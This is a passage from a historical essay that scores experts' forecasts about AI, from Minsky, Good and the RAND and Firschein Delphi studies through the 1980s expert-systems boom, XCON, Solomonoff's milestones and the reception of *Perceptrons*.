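In 1961, Marvin Minsky, a 33-year-old founder of AI research at MIT, said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". This forecast is impossible to score because he said "may". If he had said "will", it would have failed when he died in 2016.

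Minsky was firmer in 1967. He was convinced that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. It is debatable whether the AI systems of late 2026 fit his description. If they have only just come to fit it, his prediction was 29 to 34 years too early, and AI took 2.0 to 2.4 times as long as he expected. If they do not fit it yet, his error was larger.

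ARPA's money arrived between Minsky's two statements, so his growing confidence fits the idea that expectations rose with the field's fortunes. I.J. Good's predicted dates, however, moved later. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. His guess assumed that such a machine would be built within a century, which he considered more likely than not.

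When Good gave 1978 as his date in 1962, he also explained how it might happen. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A far more expensive version could match the latent intelligence of a baby, and a little more money would produce a baby Newton. People could then educate this machine and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, which would set off an explosion of scientific progress. He estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

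By 1965 Good said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century, and by 1970 he had moved his date to about 1994. The three dated forecasts have horizons of 20, 16 and 24 years. The last and longest followed the largest expansion of AI funding until then. No scientific explosion of the kind Good described has clearly happened, so the 1962 forecast has an error of at least +48 years and a ratio of at least 4. The 1970 forecast did better, with a ratio of at least 2.3, but was still far too early.

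### The quotation in *Life*

The most extreme early forecast appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, in an article by Brad Darrach about a Stanford Research Institute robot. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and soon educate itself to genius level. Other researchers supposedly thought this a little wishful and suggested 15 years instead.

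Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and told an interviewer in the 1990s that the quotation was made up. Muehlhauser lists good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could roam the Moon for months without instructions, when it could hardly manage a straight corridor. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or badly out of context.

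It's less clear what Minsky did think in 1970. He later recalled agreeing with a remark by John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing this remark is from 1981, and the earliest for McCarthy saying something similar is from 1977. Both men may have attributed their later caution to their earlier selves. The quotation should not count as a forecast by Minsky, but excluding it does not make him a sceptic, because the 1967 statement is in his own book.

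### The doubters

J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist, argued in 1960 that people and computers would first work as partners, with people setting goals and judging results while machines did the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That would leave about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, although Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500, a range so wide that it could hardly be wrong. The partnership did arrive, and it lasted much longer than 15 years. Two years later, Licklider became the first head of ARPA's computing office and funded the boom in AI, though he was more cautious than some of the researchers he funded.

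Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth workshop, gave more specific reasons for doubt. At a 1961 panel he said that pattern recognition, judgment and insight were unusually difficult for computers and might require a different type of machine. Each function of such a machine would be spread over many components, and no single component's job would be easy to describe. Deep learning has these properties, although it runs on digital computers.

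In 1963 Shannon expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve networks for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Over the same period he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming, Simon's approach of searching by rules of thumb. He thought machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Shannon was right about nerve networks and about cleverer machines being far off, but somewhat too optimistic about heuristic programming. He also warned that technology forecasts tend to be too conservative, because people assume progress is linear when it is exponential.

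At the same panel, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no expert on computers, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy called Pierce's picture "almost completely false" because it ignored how fast the field was moving. Minsky then offered to bet that an IBM 704, a computer from the mid-1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if it had the right program. Pierce, who chaired the ALPAC panel five years later, asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

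The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most thorough attack in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He saw quick early success followed by stagnation in game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition. He argued that progress stalled because a program that follows explicit rules has to search through the possibilities, and their number grows too fast for better rules or faster computers to keep up. People, in his view, notice what matters in a situation without checking every possibility, and they tolerate ambiguity until the context resolves it.

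Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the report he concluded that its criticisms were largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus worded them carelessly, often writing that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant that it was impossible with the symbolic methods of the time. Digital computers running neural networks have since done many of these things. Dreyfus also emphasized how badly computers played chess, but he lost a game to one in 1967.

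Some critics made weak arguments. In a 1961 book, the librarian Mortimer Taube relied on Gödel's theorem, which shows that formal systems of mathematics leave some true statements unprovable, but he did not explain why the human brain should escape a limit that applied to machines. Readers in the 1960s had to distinguish weak critics like Taube from stronger ones like Dreyfus without knowing how the field would turn out. Muehlhauser guesses that someone who spent more than 40 hours on the question would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, while someone who spent fewer than 15, mostly with the optimists, might well have believed the optimists.

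### RAND's automation panel, 1964

A Delphi study is a survey in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Gordon and Helmer ran one at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force (*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, 1964). They approached about 150 people, and 82 replied at least once, just over half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered subjects from space travel to war, and each answered four questionnaires over several months. On average, only 14 or 15 people per panel replied in each round. For each event, experts gave the year by which they thought it had an even chance of having happened.

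Gordon and Helmer charted the automation panel's 25 developments in order of their median dates. The text states only some of these dates, but the order sets limits for the others. The median date for a translator with correct grammar falls between those for air traffic control that tracks every aircraft (1974) and widespread automatic decision-making by managers (1979). The science panel was even more hopeful, with a median date for automated translators between 1971 and 1975, though its entry did not mention grammar.

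The next relevant item was a machine that would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150, which the chart places later than 1979. Gordon and Helmer included it in their sketch of the world in 2000 but not in the one for 1984, so the median was probably between those years. The sketch for 2000 mentions only "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", the phrase that Open Philanthropy found too vague to judge. The question was much clearer. "Comprehend" meant being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, so a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

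Automated highways and automatic pilots for cars appear just before an item dated 2010 and are missing from the sketch for 2000, which suggests a median between 2000 and 2010. Opinions about distant events varied widely. The automation panel's median for a direct brain-computer link that would extend human intelligence was 2010, but the middle half of its answers ran from 1985 to 2600.

In 2020, RAND revisited the study in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), which counts automated translators and grammar assistants among the predictions that came true. But grammatically reliable translation came about four decades after the automation panel's date. Experts look much better when judged on whether their predictions came true than on when they did. The original study's population panel made a large error in the opposite direction, expecting about 8 billion people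 by 2100, when the world already had 7.8 billion by 2020.

### Products for the 1980s

Nine years later, a second Delphi study surveyed AI researchers themselves. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) listed possible products and asked experts when prototypes and commercial versions would appear. The four researchers worked at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute. They reported in IEEE Spectrum (1974) that 41 specialists took part in three rounds and that the list had 21 products.

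The magazine article gave expected prototype dates for nine of the products:

| Product | Prototypes expected |
|---|---|
| Identification of people by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s |
| Industrial robot that sees and handles parts | About 1980 |
| Automatic medical diagnostician | About 1980 |
| Order taker that understands spoken requests | About 1980 |
| General game player, from novice to master level | By 1980 |
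| Robot tutor close to the level of a human teacher | Early 1980s |
| System that monitors incoming data and draws inferences | Early 1980s |
| Typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s |

Engineers at a separate workshop in San Francisco considered all nine products feasible and likely within 15 years. They put four more in the same category, including a machine that would use the eyes and brain of an animal.

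Firschein and colleagues knew that forecasters tend to overestimate near-term progress and underestimate long-term progress. They also described weaknesses in their method. The three rounds took each expert about five hours, and some who disliked the approach answered half-heartedly. Experts rated their knowledge modestly while novices inflated theirs, so the ratings bunched in the middle and the researchers could not use them to give the best-informed people more weight.

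The same article soberly describes what AI could not do. Programs could not find a good way to represent a problem on their own, theorem provers slowed down as they acquired more facts, and a satisfactory solution to machine perception was still far away. These limits are hard to reconcile with the forecast of a dictation machine in 12 years. Perhaps the experts imagined each product as a separate engineering job and did not ask how many of the unsolved problems it depended on.

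### How far off the forecasts were

The next table scores forecasts that have a reasonably clear outcome, though the outcome dates are judgments. For example, Microsoft reported in 2016 that its software transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers, but dictation software for continuous speech had been on sale since 1997. Using 1997 instead of 2016 reduces the error for the typewriter forecast from +31 years to +12.

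| Forecast | Made | Date forecast | Outcome used | Error in years | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert: translation in important fields | 1954 | 1959 | 1977, METEO | +18 | 4.6 |
| Simon: chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997, Deep Blue | +30 | 4.0 |
| Simon: important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | 1996, Robbins conjecture | +29 | 3.9 |
| RAND panel: translation with correct grammar | 1964 | 1974–1979 | 2016, Google's neural translator | +37 to +42 | 3.5 to 5.2 |
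| RAND panel: IQ score above 150 | 1964 | Probably 1984–2000 | 2023, ChatGPT on verbal questions | +23 to +39 | 1.6 to 3.0 |
| RAND panel: automatic driving | 1964 | Probably 2000–2010 | 2020, driverless taxis open to the public in Phoenix | +10 to +20 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Firschein study: robot that sees and handles parts | 1973 | 1980 | About 1980, General Motors | 0 | 1.0 |
| Firschein study: dictation typewriter | 1973 | 1985 | 2016, Microsoft | +31 | 3.6 |
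| Firschein study: general game player | 1973 | 1980 | 2017, AlphaZero | +37 | 6.3 |

None of the nine events clearly came before its forecast date, and the median ratio is close to 4. Several outcomes only partly match the forecasts, so counting them favors the forecasters. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules but did not play bridge or Monopoly, which were also on the 1973 list of games. Driverless taxis are counted as the outcome for automated highways, although they are a different technology.

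The forecast that got the timing right was the least ambitious. Hitachi already had a robot that used a television camera to pick objects off a conveyor belt, and a General Motors laboratory had shown a system that mounted wheels by sight, so the experts had only to predict that engineers would improve existing machines. Forecasts for products that needed to understand language or handle unfamiliar tasks were usually off by a factor of three or more. The RAND panel's forecast for driving had the longest horizon in the table and one of the lowest ratios, so a distant date did not mean a worse forecast in relative terms.

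By 1972, Dostert's and Simon's predicted dates had passed, which was reason enough to distrust the next ten-year promise about chess or translation. But nobody yet knew whether to double the predicted time or quadruple it.

### The 1972 poll and the year of judgment

One survey from these years asked directly about human-level AI. Michie reported it in February 1973, when he was head of the Edinburgh laboratory whose funding was in danger. The 67 people polled were British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's article gives little detail about the method and that he may not have run the poll himself.

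Respondents estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that (the figures total 101% because of rounding). About half of those who answered a separate question thought the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs was negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

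Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers to the question about dates and thinks respondents had only five options, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have chosen 50. If the answers are round numbers, the median is 50 years, or 2022. If the answers are ranges and the middle group was spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median is about 42 years, or 2014.

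Whether these scientists were too optimistic depends on when one asks. The table measures each error from the last year that the answer allowed.

| Year of judgment | Within 20 years (27%) | 20 to 50 years (32%) | More than 50 years (42%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Open, two years left | Open | Open |
| 2012 | Too early by at least 20 years | Open, ten years left | Open |
| 2026, if no system qualifies yet | Too early by at least 34 years | Too early by at least 4 years | Right so far |
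| 2026, if a system from 2023–2026 qualifies | Too early by 31 to 34 years | Too early by 1 to 4 years | Right |

In 1990, as the market for expert systems collapsed, the most optimistic answers looked sure to be wrong but had not yet been proved so. By early 2012 they had been proved wrong, and 2022 seemed very soon for a field that was only beginning to recover. Someone judging the poll then would probably have called three in five respondents too optimistic. Three years later, Grace pointed out that almost three quarters of the answers had still not been shown wrong.

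In late 2026, AI systems outperform trained adults at many intellectual tasks, though people disagree about whether this amounts to adult human intelligence. If it does, the median answer, 2022, was at most four years too early. That is a ratio of no more than 1.08, far better than Simon's or Good's predictions. The 42% did well either way, but their answer was also the safest. It covered everything from 51 years to never, so the poll could hardly have shown that anyone was too pessimistic.

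### How far experts shared the optimism

The poll shows roughly how many people agreed with the famous statements. Simon's 20 years from 1960 and Good's 16 years from 1962 match the answer "within 20 years", which 27% of respondents gave. Minsky's "generation" is a little longer, and about 38% expected human-level AI within 30 years if answers in the middle group were evenly spread. Most respondents were more cautious than all three men, although they worked in or near the field and had reasons to believe in it. The poll also greatly outweighs the individual quotations. Grace found only eleven other forecasts from before 1980 in a well-known collection, and most were public statements by people who had chosen to speak.

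Michie was cautious too, at a time when bold promises might have helped Edinburgh. He wrote that primitive but complete models of an intelligent system seemed "not very far off", but left open how long it would take to bring them close to human ability. He observed that a trip to the tobacconist and back was much harder for a machine than a flight to the Moon, because the stairs might be blocked or the door locked. He thought there was no objective basis for predicting the field's rate of progress.

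No earlier poll asked the same question, so we can't tell whether opinion had cooled by 1972 or had been divided all along. Good's predicted dates moved later, which suggests cooling. According to Muehlhauser's histories, most AI researchers had also begun to see how hard the problem was by the early to middle 1970s. But Shannon and Pierce were unconvinced in 1961, and Shannon described a chart on which a colleague had placed computer scientists along a spectrum of belief in thinking machines. Both explanations are probably partly true.

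If expectations had cooled by the time of the 1972 poll, it was too early for the cuts to have caused much of the change. The Lighthill report had not yet been published, George Heilmeier would not take over at DARPA for another three years, and Stanford's ARPA budget was still roughly level. A better explanation is that researchers had by then seen translation fail, chess programs fall short of the 1967 deadline and successful demonstrations break down on larger problems. The specialists in the Firschein study were still optimistic about products. They expected robot tutors and dictation machines within about a decade, even though the study's abstract described machines as "still remote" from human thought.

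## What did experts expect during the expert-systems boom of the 1980s?

The specialists of 1973 were hopeful about products and cautious about human-level intelligence, and this division widened in the 1980s. Most public forecasts from the boom were about expert systems, their sales or the results of national research programmes, and only a handful gave a date for human-level AI. Much of the commercial hope was based on one program, which the computer maker DEC used to check its customers' orders.

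### How XCON worked

DEC let buyers of its VAX computers choose from about 400 parts, so almost every order was different. Some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that would not work together. Technical editors corrected the orders by hand, which held up production, and DEC had failed several times to write a conventional program for the job. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on an expert system called R1, which DEC later renamed XCON.

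McDermott explains the design in *The Formative Years*. A database described the parts. A working memory listed the parts on the order and recorded how the program had arranged them so far. The expertise was in a set of if-then rules. Here is one in simplified form: if the next module to place connects several terminals and has no panel space yet, and a suitable slot is free, then check for panel space.

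On each cycle, the program found every rule whose conditions matched the working memory, applied one of them and updated the memory. If one matching rule was a special case of another, the program applied the more specific one. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three choices at each. The program never had to undo a choice, because the rules contained enough information for it to place each part correctly the first time.

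The first version of R1 took about three months to build and had 250 rules. It could handle simple orders, and McDermott guessed from its mistakes on harder ones that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 it had 750 rules, so the first version had really had about a third. Six experts then checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC began to use it regularly in January 1980. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, a DEC employee, put the total at 2,500 rules a few years later, ten times as many as in the first version.

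Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the development of the first expert systems, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a skilled professional. XCON needed more rules than that for one narrow job, and the number kept growing as DEC changed its products.

### What XCON's savings suggested

The usual figure for XCON's savings is $40 million a year, but its basis is uncertain. Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, attributes it to DEC and says it covers XCON and a related system combined. A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes gives the same amount for XCON alone by 1986, while Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives $25 million. Trappl (1986), in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that DEC had not yet published a figure. Teaching material from the University of Auckland says that XCON cost DEC many millions.

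XCON probably still paid for itself. If each of the 59 people who maintained DEC's expert systems in 1989 cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, well below the lower estimate of the savings.

Other companies could reasonably conclude that expert systems worked, but they had less reason to expect returns like XCON's. According to the same textbook, the chemical company DuPont had 100 systems in use and saved about $10 million a year. That is about $100,000 per system, while the estimates for XCON are 250 to 400 times as much.

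XCON had also succeeded on an unusually suitable task. John McDermott's group had nearly started with DEC's PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many parts as the computers it chose instead, and less precise rules for combining them. McDermott thought that DEC would then probably never have adopted XCON. Someone who knew only that an expert system had solved a problem where ordinary programming had failed could easily overestimate how many other problems such systems could solve.

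DEC's staff recognised early that expert systems were also difficult to maintain. The DEC engineers who took over XCON had little training in AI and needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned other companies against inflated expectations.

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up systems from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. About a third were still thriving in 1992, but companies had abandoned most of the systems or let them fall into disuse. This was mainly because users did not accept them, developers left, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because the systems failed technically or economically. Experts were therefore often right to expect these programs to work, but usually wrong if they assumed that companies would keep using them.

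### Sales forecasts

The errors are easiest to measure in sales forecasts. In the early 1980s, analysts expected AI sales to reach billions of dollars within a decade. Gill reports that one market predicted to be worth $4 billion turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

Forecasts for a single year were also too high. The editor of a trade newsletter made predictions for 1989 about the software tools that companies used to build their own expert systems. The editor compared these predictions with the results in Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990).

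| US sales | Estimate for 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Estimate for 1989 | Result as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized tools, units | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| Mainframe tools, units | 175 | 400 | 237 | 59% |
| Mainframe tools, revenue | $11 million | $25 million | $22 million | 88% |

The estimates are rough because the editor pieced them together from vendors and customers, and many vendors were reluctant to talk after a disappointing year. Sales of both kinds of tool still grew in 1989. The forecasts failed because they assumed much faster growth, and in one case because they started from a 1988 figure that mistakenly included European sales.

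The newsletter's editor was hopeful again about the next few years. Several vendors had gone out of business in 1987 and 1988, but he thought the market entered 1990 in its best shape for three years and that 1991 and 1992 would be better still. He did correctly expect the use of Lisp workstations to decline. A later British survey, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that organisations were making very little use of the technology.

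Some sellers made much bolder claims than the analysts. At the American AI conference in Austin in August 1984, one company advertised its expert-system software with the words "We've built a better brain", according to a report from the Alicia Patterson Foundation.

### What the national programmes promised

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could address in ordinary language. The planners wanted machines that could perform between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second, and a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

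When the main project ended in 1992, its engineers had built parallel computers that reached roughly the lower end of the target speed. Few companies wanted them, because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap. The project did not meet its translation target. If Google's neural translator of 2016 counts as meeting it, that happened about 25 years late.

Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck made the project famous in the United States with their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983). Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake America in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested heavily in expert systems. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program" for them.

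Japan did not overtake the United States, but Feigenbaum's warning was conditional and the American government did spend much more, so the outcome does not settle whether he was wrong. The Japanese project's own results are better evidence, and they suggest that its approach would not have given Japan the lead even if the United States had done nothing.

The American response included the Defense Department's Strategic Computing Initiative, which had three main applications: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Its planners assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware. They scheduled the vehicle to demonstrate road-following in 1985 and obstacle avoidance in 1986, and to travel across open country after that.

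The vehicle met the first goal in a limited way, following about a kilometre of road at walking pace in May 1985. In 1987 it crossed some 600 metres of rough ground at about 3 km/h. These were real advances, but the vehicle was far from military use, and DARPA dropped the project at the end of that year. In 2005 a driverless car from Stanford won a DARPA race across 212 km of desert. Strategic Computing's work on speech recognition went better, and a vehicle project it funded at Carnegie Mellon contributed to later self-driving cars.

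Douglas Lenat, who led the everyday-knowledge project Cyc, estimated the effort it would take instead of giving a date. He thought that entering an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc would know enough to learn everything else by reading books and newspapers. Even with the 400 researchers that Haigh reports, the work would have taken five years.

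Cyc has since grown to about 30 million rules, but it still cannot learn on its own. Haigh attributes this partly to the impossibility of building a single consistent body of knowledge, so Lenat's mistake went beyond underestimating the amount of typing. Computers did eventually learn from books and newspapers, but through neural networks that started without a hand-written store of facts.

### The "Dark Ages of AI" panel

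*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion from the same Austin conference where exhibitors advertised better brains. The chair, Drew McDermott of Yale, described "deep unease" among researchers with more than about four years in the field. He asked the panel to suppose that everything went wrong within five years, a scenario that can mostly be checked against later events.

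| Worst case for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles fail to roll and Strategic Computing collapses | Mostly true: the vehicle drove short distances, but DARPA dropped it and moved its computing money elsewhere |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government immediately leaves computing | Half true: the project disappointed, but it ran until 1992 and the government went on funding computer research |
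| Every start-up fails | False: several failed, but others found a market |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Partly true: major companies cut back, but Texas Instruments was still selling Lisp workstations |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | False: grants became harder to win in the 1990s but did not stop |
| Researchers rename their projects | Largely true, though mostly in the 1990s |

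The prediction of disaster was right about the direction of events and strikingly accurate in some details, but companies kept buying expert systems and governments kept paying for research. Haigh therefore overstates the prediction's accuracy in writing that by the end of the decade the disaster was happening "just as described".

Drew McDermott thought this scenario was not very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". His talk made the phrase "AI winter" famous, but his forecast was too optimistic.

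Roger Schank, also of Yale, was the most pessimistic speaker. When a former student asked him whether doomsday was coming, he said yes. He expected large companies to fill their new AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. When those groups produced little, company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Defense Department, and research would suffer. Schank had once told a colleague that he could solve certain hard problems in ten years. Ten years later he had not solved them, and he now thought even fifty might not be enough.

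Schank also complained that expectations were too low in one respect. He said researchers had stopped trying to understand intelligence because joining a start-up or building another expert system was easier. He had just started a company himself, but said its educational software contained no AI.

Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, correctly expected many failures and a shakeout among makers of AI computers and expert-system companies. He also expected government funding to continue and probably grow, which it did for the next few years but not in the 1990s. An audience member asked whether DARPA might again abandon a programme, as it had abandoned speech recognition in the 1970s. Ohlander thought the chances were "nil". DARPA did keep funding speech recognition this time, but it gave up on the autonomous vehicle three years later.

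B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk" instead of a winter. He criticised the belief that expert systems would become intelligent if programmers simply gave them 30,000 rules or faster computers. He thought useful products would be about 10% AI and 90% other software. He was still confident that DARPA would get its money's worth and that the next four or five years would be among the most exciting in the field.

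John McDermott, XCON's creator, questioned whether disappointment would lead to a backlash. He thought managers would learn that some projects fail and that even good expert systems make mistakes, and would adjust. Someone in the audience then asked for examples of successful systems other than his own. He named several but did not know how much the companies used them or how much money the systems saved.

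The remaining speaker, Mitchell Waldrop of *Science* magazine, had recently met members of the public at a seminar on AI. They believed computers could do almost anything, but had modest expectations when he asked about particular uses. He thought their fears about jobs and privacy deserved as much attention as their hopes.

### Earlier warnings in *Fortune*

Some senior researchers had already cautioned the business press. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that he feared a fad would create romantic expectations and end in "great disappointment, as happened before". He also recalled that researchers had exaggerated more and more when money was scarce. If he was right, funding shortages as well as booms could lead researchers to overpromise in public.

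Two years later Marvin Minsky and Schank told the magazine that expert systems mostly used programming techniques from about 20 years earlier, which cheaper computers had made practical. They said significant advances would require new breakthroughs. Both articles were by the same writer, who thought that a diagnostic program that combined the knowledge of several medical specialists and outperformed any doctor was almost certainly "years and years away". No such program arrived during the boom or the following decade.

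### The few forecasts of human-level AI

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and David Waltz, an AI researcher, published forecasts of human-level AI in this period. Muehlhauser points out that they extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's, and that their reasoning had little to do with expert systems.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. By 2017, well before 2030, a graphics processor costing about $700 could perform that many simple calculations a second. This did not make the computer as intelligent as a person, because intelligence also depends on software.

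Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, instead set out a chain of milestones and estimated the time between them. Ray Solomonoff had attended the Dartmouth workshop and worked on a mathematical theory of learning from data. The dates below use his most likely range for the first milestone and treat his "few years" for the third as three to five.

| Milestone | Estimated time | Resulting dates |
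|---|---|---|
| A general theory of problem solving | 2 to 25 years from 1985 | 1987–2010 |
| Machines that can work usefully on improving themselves and read almost any English text | 5 to 10 years more | 1992–2020 |
| Problem solving near human level in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years more | 1995–2025 |
| Capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years more | 2005–2035 |
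| Many times that capacity | About 11 years more | 2016–2046 |

The first step was the weakest. Solomonoff thought that anything from 1 to 50 years was possible, and every later date depended on it.

He derived the last step from two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, including machines that do the work of researchers, with its starting size set at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on new machines:

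dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation means that the community grows faster when the same money buys more computing power. The second means that a larger community improves computers faster. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that a community of constant size would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Growth therefore increases with the square of the community's size, and the size reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes 11.1 years if the yearly spending would buy a tenth of the original community's capacity at the starting price. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop being valid, but he thought a hundredfold increase within those 11 years was very likely.

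The AI systems of late 2026 have arguably reached the third milestone, since they solve hard problems in mathematics and science at least as well as many specialists. If that happened in 2025, it was at the end of Solomonoff's likely range and 15 years after its midpoint. Measured from the midpoint, the horizon ratio is 1.6, much better than the ratio of about 4 for Simon's forecasts. Solomonoff was also right that a machine would have to learn English, because word meanings vary too much with context for people to program them by hand. But researchers reached the milestone without first finding the general theory that he considered the main bottleneck.

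The boom did not make Solomonoff more hopeful about that theory. He complained that the commercial success of expert systems was drawing bright graduate students away from work on it. Extra money and staff for AI could therefore be a reason to expect human-level AI to arrive later, if they went to the wrong kind of work.

### Which experts were too optimistic

Market analysts erred most consistently. They had few past sales to learn from, and their forecasts were too high both one year and about ten years ahead. The planners of the Japanese and American programmes also promised too much, but a programme's goals are weak evidence of what its managers believed, because governments are more likely to fund ambitious targets than modest ones. Ohlander openly expected failures and a shakeout, though he was too confident that DARPA's support would last.

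Researchers who founded companies did not agree with one another. Feigenbaum, who cofounded three, made some of the boldest claims. John McDermott, who founded one, was calm about the danger of a backlash but modest about how much AI had achieved. Schank also had a company, and he gave the gloomiest talk in Austin. With so few people, it's hard to tell whether a financial interest made researchers more optimistic.

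Among senior researchers, Minsky, Schank and Winston correctly saw that expert systems were a limited technology. Drew McDermott and Chandrasekaran understood the limits but underestimated the slump, while Lenat greatly underestimated what Cyc would need. Contributors to Trappl's edited volume disagreed about AI's effect on jobs. Schank and his co-author Stephen Slade thought unemployment from AI was unlikely to be much of a concern within ten years, whereas Margaret Boden expected AI to decimate traditional clerical and manufacturing jobs.

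There is therefore strong evidence of systematic overoptimism about sales and ambitious programmes, but only weak evidence of it about human-level AI, about which few people made forecasts. Not all experts got carried away, since well-known researchers issued public warnings while money was pouring in.

These warnings do not show what the median researcher believed. Drew McDermott attributed the unease to people with more than about four years in the field, who may have been a minority because AI had grown so fast. The organisers had also chosen the speakers to discuss a possible disaster. Chandrasekaran, who thought customers expected too much, was still very hopeful about the research.

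Muehlhauser knows of no poll between 1972 and 2005 that asked experts when human-level AI would arrive. Trappl reports a 1983 survey at the main international AI conference, but it asked how to define artificial intelligence and received 143 different answers.

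## Were experts too pessimistic before the deep learning revival?

In the usual story, experts were too pessimistic during the slump that followed the expert-systems boom. They may have been too pessimistic about neural networks, the method that later revived the field, or about AI as a whole. These two claims need separate evidence, because a researcher could think neural networks were hopeless and still expect human-level AI by another route. Textbooks, conference records and two bets show what people thought of neural networks. For AI as a whole, there are several polls from 2005 to 2013 and a few forecasts whose target dates have since passed.

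### What *Perceptrons* proved

Frank Rosenblatt built the best-known early neural network, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s with military funding. According to Communications of the ACM, a 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 weights, which training strengthened or weakened to fit a set of examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved limits on what such machines could recognise. Many accounts blame it for stopping research on neural networks.

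A small example shows the kind of limit they had in mind. Take a unit with two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. It switches on if w₁x + w₂y is greater than a threshold t. We want it on when exactly one input is 1:

- With both inputs at 0 it must stay off, so t is at least 0.
- With either input alone it must come on, so w₁ and w₂ are both greater than t.
- With both inputs at 1 it must stay off, so w₁ + w₂ is at most t.

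The middle condition makes w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the last condition fails whatever the weights. An extra layer solves this problem. One of its units detects when at least one input is on, another detects when both are on, and the output unit comes on when the first unit is on and the second is off.

Nobody in 1969 had a good way to train a network with several layers. Minsky and Papert did not cover such networks in their proofs and offered only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement" about them. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored".

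The book also came too late to have caused the whole decline. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) drew on interviews with the researchers involved and found that two of the main groups, Bernard Widrow's and the one at the Stanford Research Institute, had already left the field. ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt continued, but the Office of Naval Research would fund only smaller projects because its officials doubted that perceptrons were useful. After Rosenblatt died in 1971, a colleague at Cornell called him a victim of the Mansfield amendment and said that his grants, once worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, had "melted like summer snow".

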